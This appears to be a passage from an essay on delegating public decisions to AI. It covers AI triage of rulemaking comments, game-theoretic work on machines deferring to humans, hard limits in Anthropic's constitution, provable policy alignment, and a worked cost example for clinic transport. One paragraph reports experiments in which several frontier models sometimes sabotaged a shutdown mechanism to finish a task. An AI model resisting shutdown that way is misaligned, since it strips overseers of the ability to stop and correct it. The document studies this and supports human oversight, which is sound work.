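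Since January, the transport department has spoken publicly more about using AI to handle comments than to write rules. In July, its deputy secretary said AI was helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract (Kristen Smith, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*, 2026). SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, adds that the department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way, because the law requires reasoned decision-making and it is generally impossible to see how current AI systems reach their conclusions. It is unclear what became of the aviation rule.

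Sorting comments is clerical work unless the model sets aside an important one. A single comment that identifies a cost or danger the agency hadn't listed matters more than 10,000 form letters in favour, and counting sentiment would miss it. Ascher suggests testing models on past rules and checking samples by hand. Suppose a model sets aside 50,000 comments as unimportant, and staff read 300 of them at random and find no mistakes. They can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but that could still leave up to 500 important comments unread.

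A separate change in April 2026 made the department's reasoning more important. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* explains that the department's rulemakings must now include a cost-benefit analysis or reasons why one isn't warranted. The department must also explain why a rule's benefits outweigh its costs, or why the rule is justified even though they don't. An official who has a model draft that last justification still has to believe it.

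The department is also considering how much supervision its AI agents need. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, the technology official Ankur Saini says people will have to step aside for some uses, such as requesting documents from trucking companies, or they will always be the limiting factor. He would start with benign decisions. A mistaken request for documents is easy to withdraw, so requesting documents is a much better task to delegate than writing a safety rule. In October the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, began studying how agencies process comments. National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* reports that the study will look at "algorithmic tools".

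### Machines that ask first

One way designers can also build in caution is to make a machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses this as a game in which the machine can act at once, do nothing, or refer its plan to a person, who either allows the plan or switches the machine off.

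Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is what the person wants and −10 if it isn't. A machine that is 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting at once. If it asks someone who always answers correctly, the bad plans never happen and it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Here are the expected values with less reliable people:

| | Machine 60% sure | Machine 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9.8 |
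| Ask someone who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Ask someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 7.9 |
| Ask someone who is wrong half the time | 1 | 4.9 |

The uncertain machine asks anyone who is reasonably reliable, while the confident machine asks only someone who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a machine always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but stays under that of an ordinary, fallible person only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what that person wants. Overconfidence in a model is therefore also dangerous because it removes the machine's reason to ask.

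The last row of the table shows a further problem. Someone who must pick between two options that are on a par may pick differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes the person look irrational to the machine. In the example, the machine would then stop asking and act alone, in the kind of case where Kozlovski most wants a person to choose. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that the options are incomparable, and building machines that can represent that answer.

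Asking takes up people's time. Saini's agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year. If each one led to a question that took ten minutes to answer, the agency would need about 50 full-time staff just for that. A system that reports every incomparable pair would add to the queue, and somebody would have to decide what happens while a question waits. The basic game also has only one person in it. Officials can tell the machine what they want, but that doesn't reveal how they should weigh dialysis patients against other residents.

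### Limits that no total can outweigh

Another approach is to rule out some actions whatever their benefits. Benavoli and colleagues rank options first by whether they obey an order to shut down, and compare their other merits only if they tie. No amount of task value can then compensate for disobedience. Giving obedience a very large weight wouldn't guarantee this, because if obeying is worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 points will outweigh it. Such a ranking violates the continuity condition for expected utility, which requires that a small enough risk of a worse outcome always be acceptable for the chance of a better one.

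If the system ranks options first by their chance of breaking the rule, it will reject a plan that saves 1,000 lives because the plan's risk of a violation is two in a billion and another option's is one in a billion. Designers can avoid this by forbidding certain acts and having the system weigh small risks alongside other harms and benefits.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, works roughly like that. For most requests, Claude is supposed to weigh the likely benefits against possible harms, considering how probable, severe and reversible the harms are and how many people they would affect. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits filter the available actions, so Claude isn't supposed to weigh them against other considerations. They apply only in clear cases, where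 Claude would knowingly be doing the forbidden thing. In less clear cases, it is supposed to weigh benefits and harms as usual.

The limits restrict Claude's own actions and don't tell it to prevent others from doing the same things, so it can always comply with all of them by refusing. This means accepting some bad results, since a refusal could let a greater harm happen. Anthropic acknowledges that a limit may be wrong in a particular case, but argues that reliability justifies accepting this. A hospital accepts the same trade-off when it forbids taking organs from healthy visitors.

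Writing down a priority doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence.

### Guarantees for an AI policy-maker

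Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask what it would take to prove in advance that a machine could set policy well. They define social welfare as an average of people's utilities, such as the ordinary mean or one that gives more weight to the worst-off. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected welfare over time is within ε of the best possible.

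They prove that such a policy exists if the machine's model of the world is accurate enough. The gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, on a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must be smaller than

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ ÷ 8R²

for every situation and every action. Here γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before, and R is the difference between the best and worst possible total welfare.

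This condition is very demanding. Suppose welfare in any year runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95, so R is 20. To guarantee a policy within 2 points of the best, the condition requires a gap below about 0.000000008. For the general clinic, whose true chance of full staffing was 70 per cent, the machine's forecast would have to be accurate to within about 0.006 of a percentage point. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, so a better proof might allow a larger gap. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions.

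The machine also has to survey a sample of people about how they would rate possible futures. The proof excludes the rule of judging a future only by how the worst-off person fares, because a sample can easily miss that person. In a city of 100,000, a survey of 1,000 residents has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The proof also assumes that people's preferences never change, that people can evaluate the whole state of society, and that we already know how to compare one person's interests with another's.

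Their more modest proposal is a filter that works with any AI system, including a language model. It blocks every action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy couldn't bring welfare back to an acceptable level. The machine only has to avoid disasters, not find the best policy. But a system with a poor model of the world can verify very few actions as safe, and eventually it stops acting altogether.

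### Whether people trust advisers that calculate

Residents might reject a system's advice even after their city had found the system sound. The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett compared reactions to human and artificial moral advisers in four experiments with about 2,600 participants (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, 2025). Participants trusted the artificial advisers less. They also distrusted advisers of either kind who based their advice on what would bring the greatest total benefit, and they expected machines to reason this way. Even participants who agreed with a machine's advice expected to disagree with its future advice more often than with a human's.

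This distrust doesn't show that the advice was bad, since people may reasonably worry that an adviser who would sacrifice one person for five might one day sacrifice them. Judging an imagined adviser is also different from using a familiar one every day. But a public body needs consent as well as good decisions, and these results suggest that a system presenting only a total would start with less public trust. Publishing the fixed limits and the name of the responsible official might help, though the experiments didn't test that.

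### A worked delegation decision

Suppose a city runs vans to its clinics and gets 10,000 requests for a seat each year. There are too few seats, so giving one person a seat means refusing another. The city council has voted on who should have priority, and its staff are deciding whether to let a language model apply the policy.

In this invented example, about 9,000 requests are routine. A wrong refusal costs the passenger perhaps £40 for a taxi, and a phone call can correct it for the next trip. The other 1,000 come from dialysis patients and others for whom a missed visit is dangerous, and the council puts the average harm of a wrong refusal at £4,000. Staff time costs £10 per request, and staff wrongly refuse 8 per cent. The model costs almost nothing and wrongly refuses 5 per cent. Having staff check the model costs £6 per request and catches 60 per cent of its errors, so 2 per cent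 are still wrongly refused.

| Expected cost per request | Routine | Dangerous to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide | £13.20 | £330 |
| Model decides alone | **£2** | £200 |
| Model decides, staff check | £6.80 | **£86** |

The best arrangement is to let the model handle routine requests and have staff check the dangerous ones. This costs £104,000 a year, compared with £218,000 for the model alone and £448,800 for staff alone. Checking is worthwhile when 0.05 × 0.6 × the harm is more than £6, so when the harm is above £200. The council's harm estimates of £40 and £4,000 don't need to be very precise, because both are far from £200.

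The checkers may get complacent. If they caught only 10 per cent of the errors, a dangerous request would cost £186 instead of £86. The city could test the checkers by occasionally slipping in a known mistake. It could also set a fixed rule that the model can never refuse a dialysis patient without a person's agreement.

An average error rate of 5 per cent can also hide unjust differences between groups. The model might be wrong 3 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of applicants and 23 per cent of the time for the remaining tenth, perhaps people who write little English. Before relying on the model, the city should have staff decide a few hundred requests without seeing its answers, including enough from each group to compare, and investigate the cases where staff and the model disagree. A named manager should hear appeals and have the power to switch the model off.

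The city, by contrast, chooses between the two clinics only once and can't easily undo the choice. The councillors have time to read both proposals, and the result reverses at £235 per resident. A model could still suggest home dialysis, check the arithmetic and look for weaknesses in the hiring forecast. But the vote should stay with the councillors, whom residents can remove at the next election.
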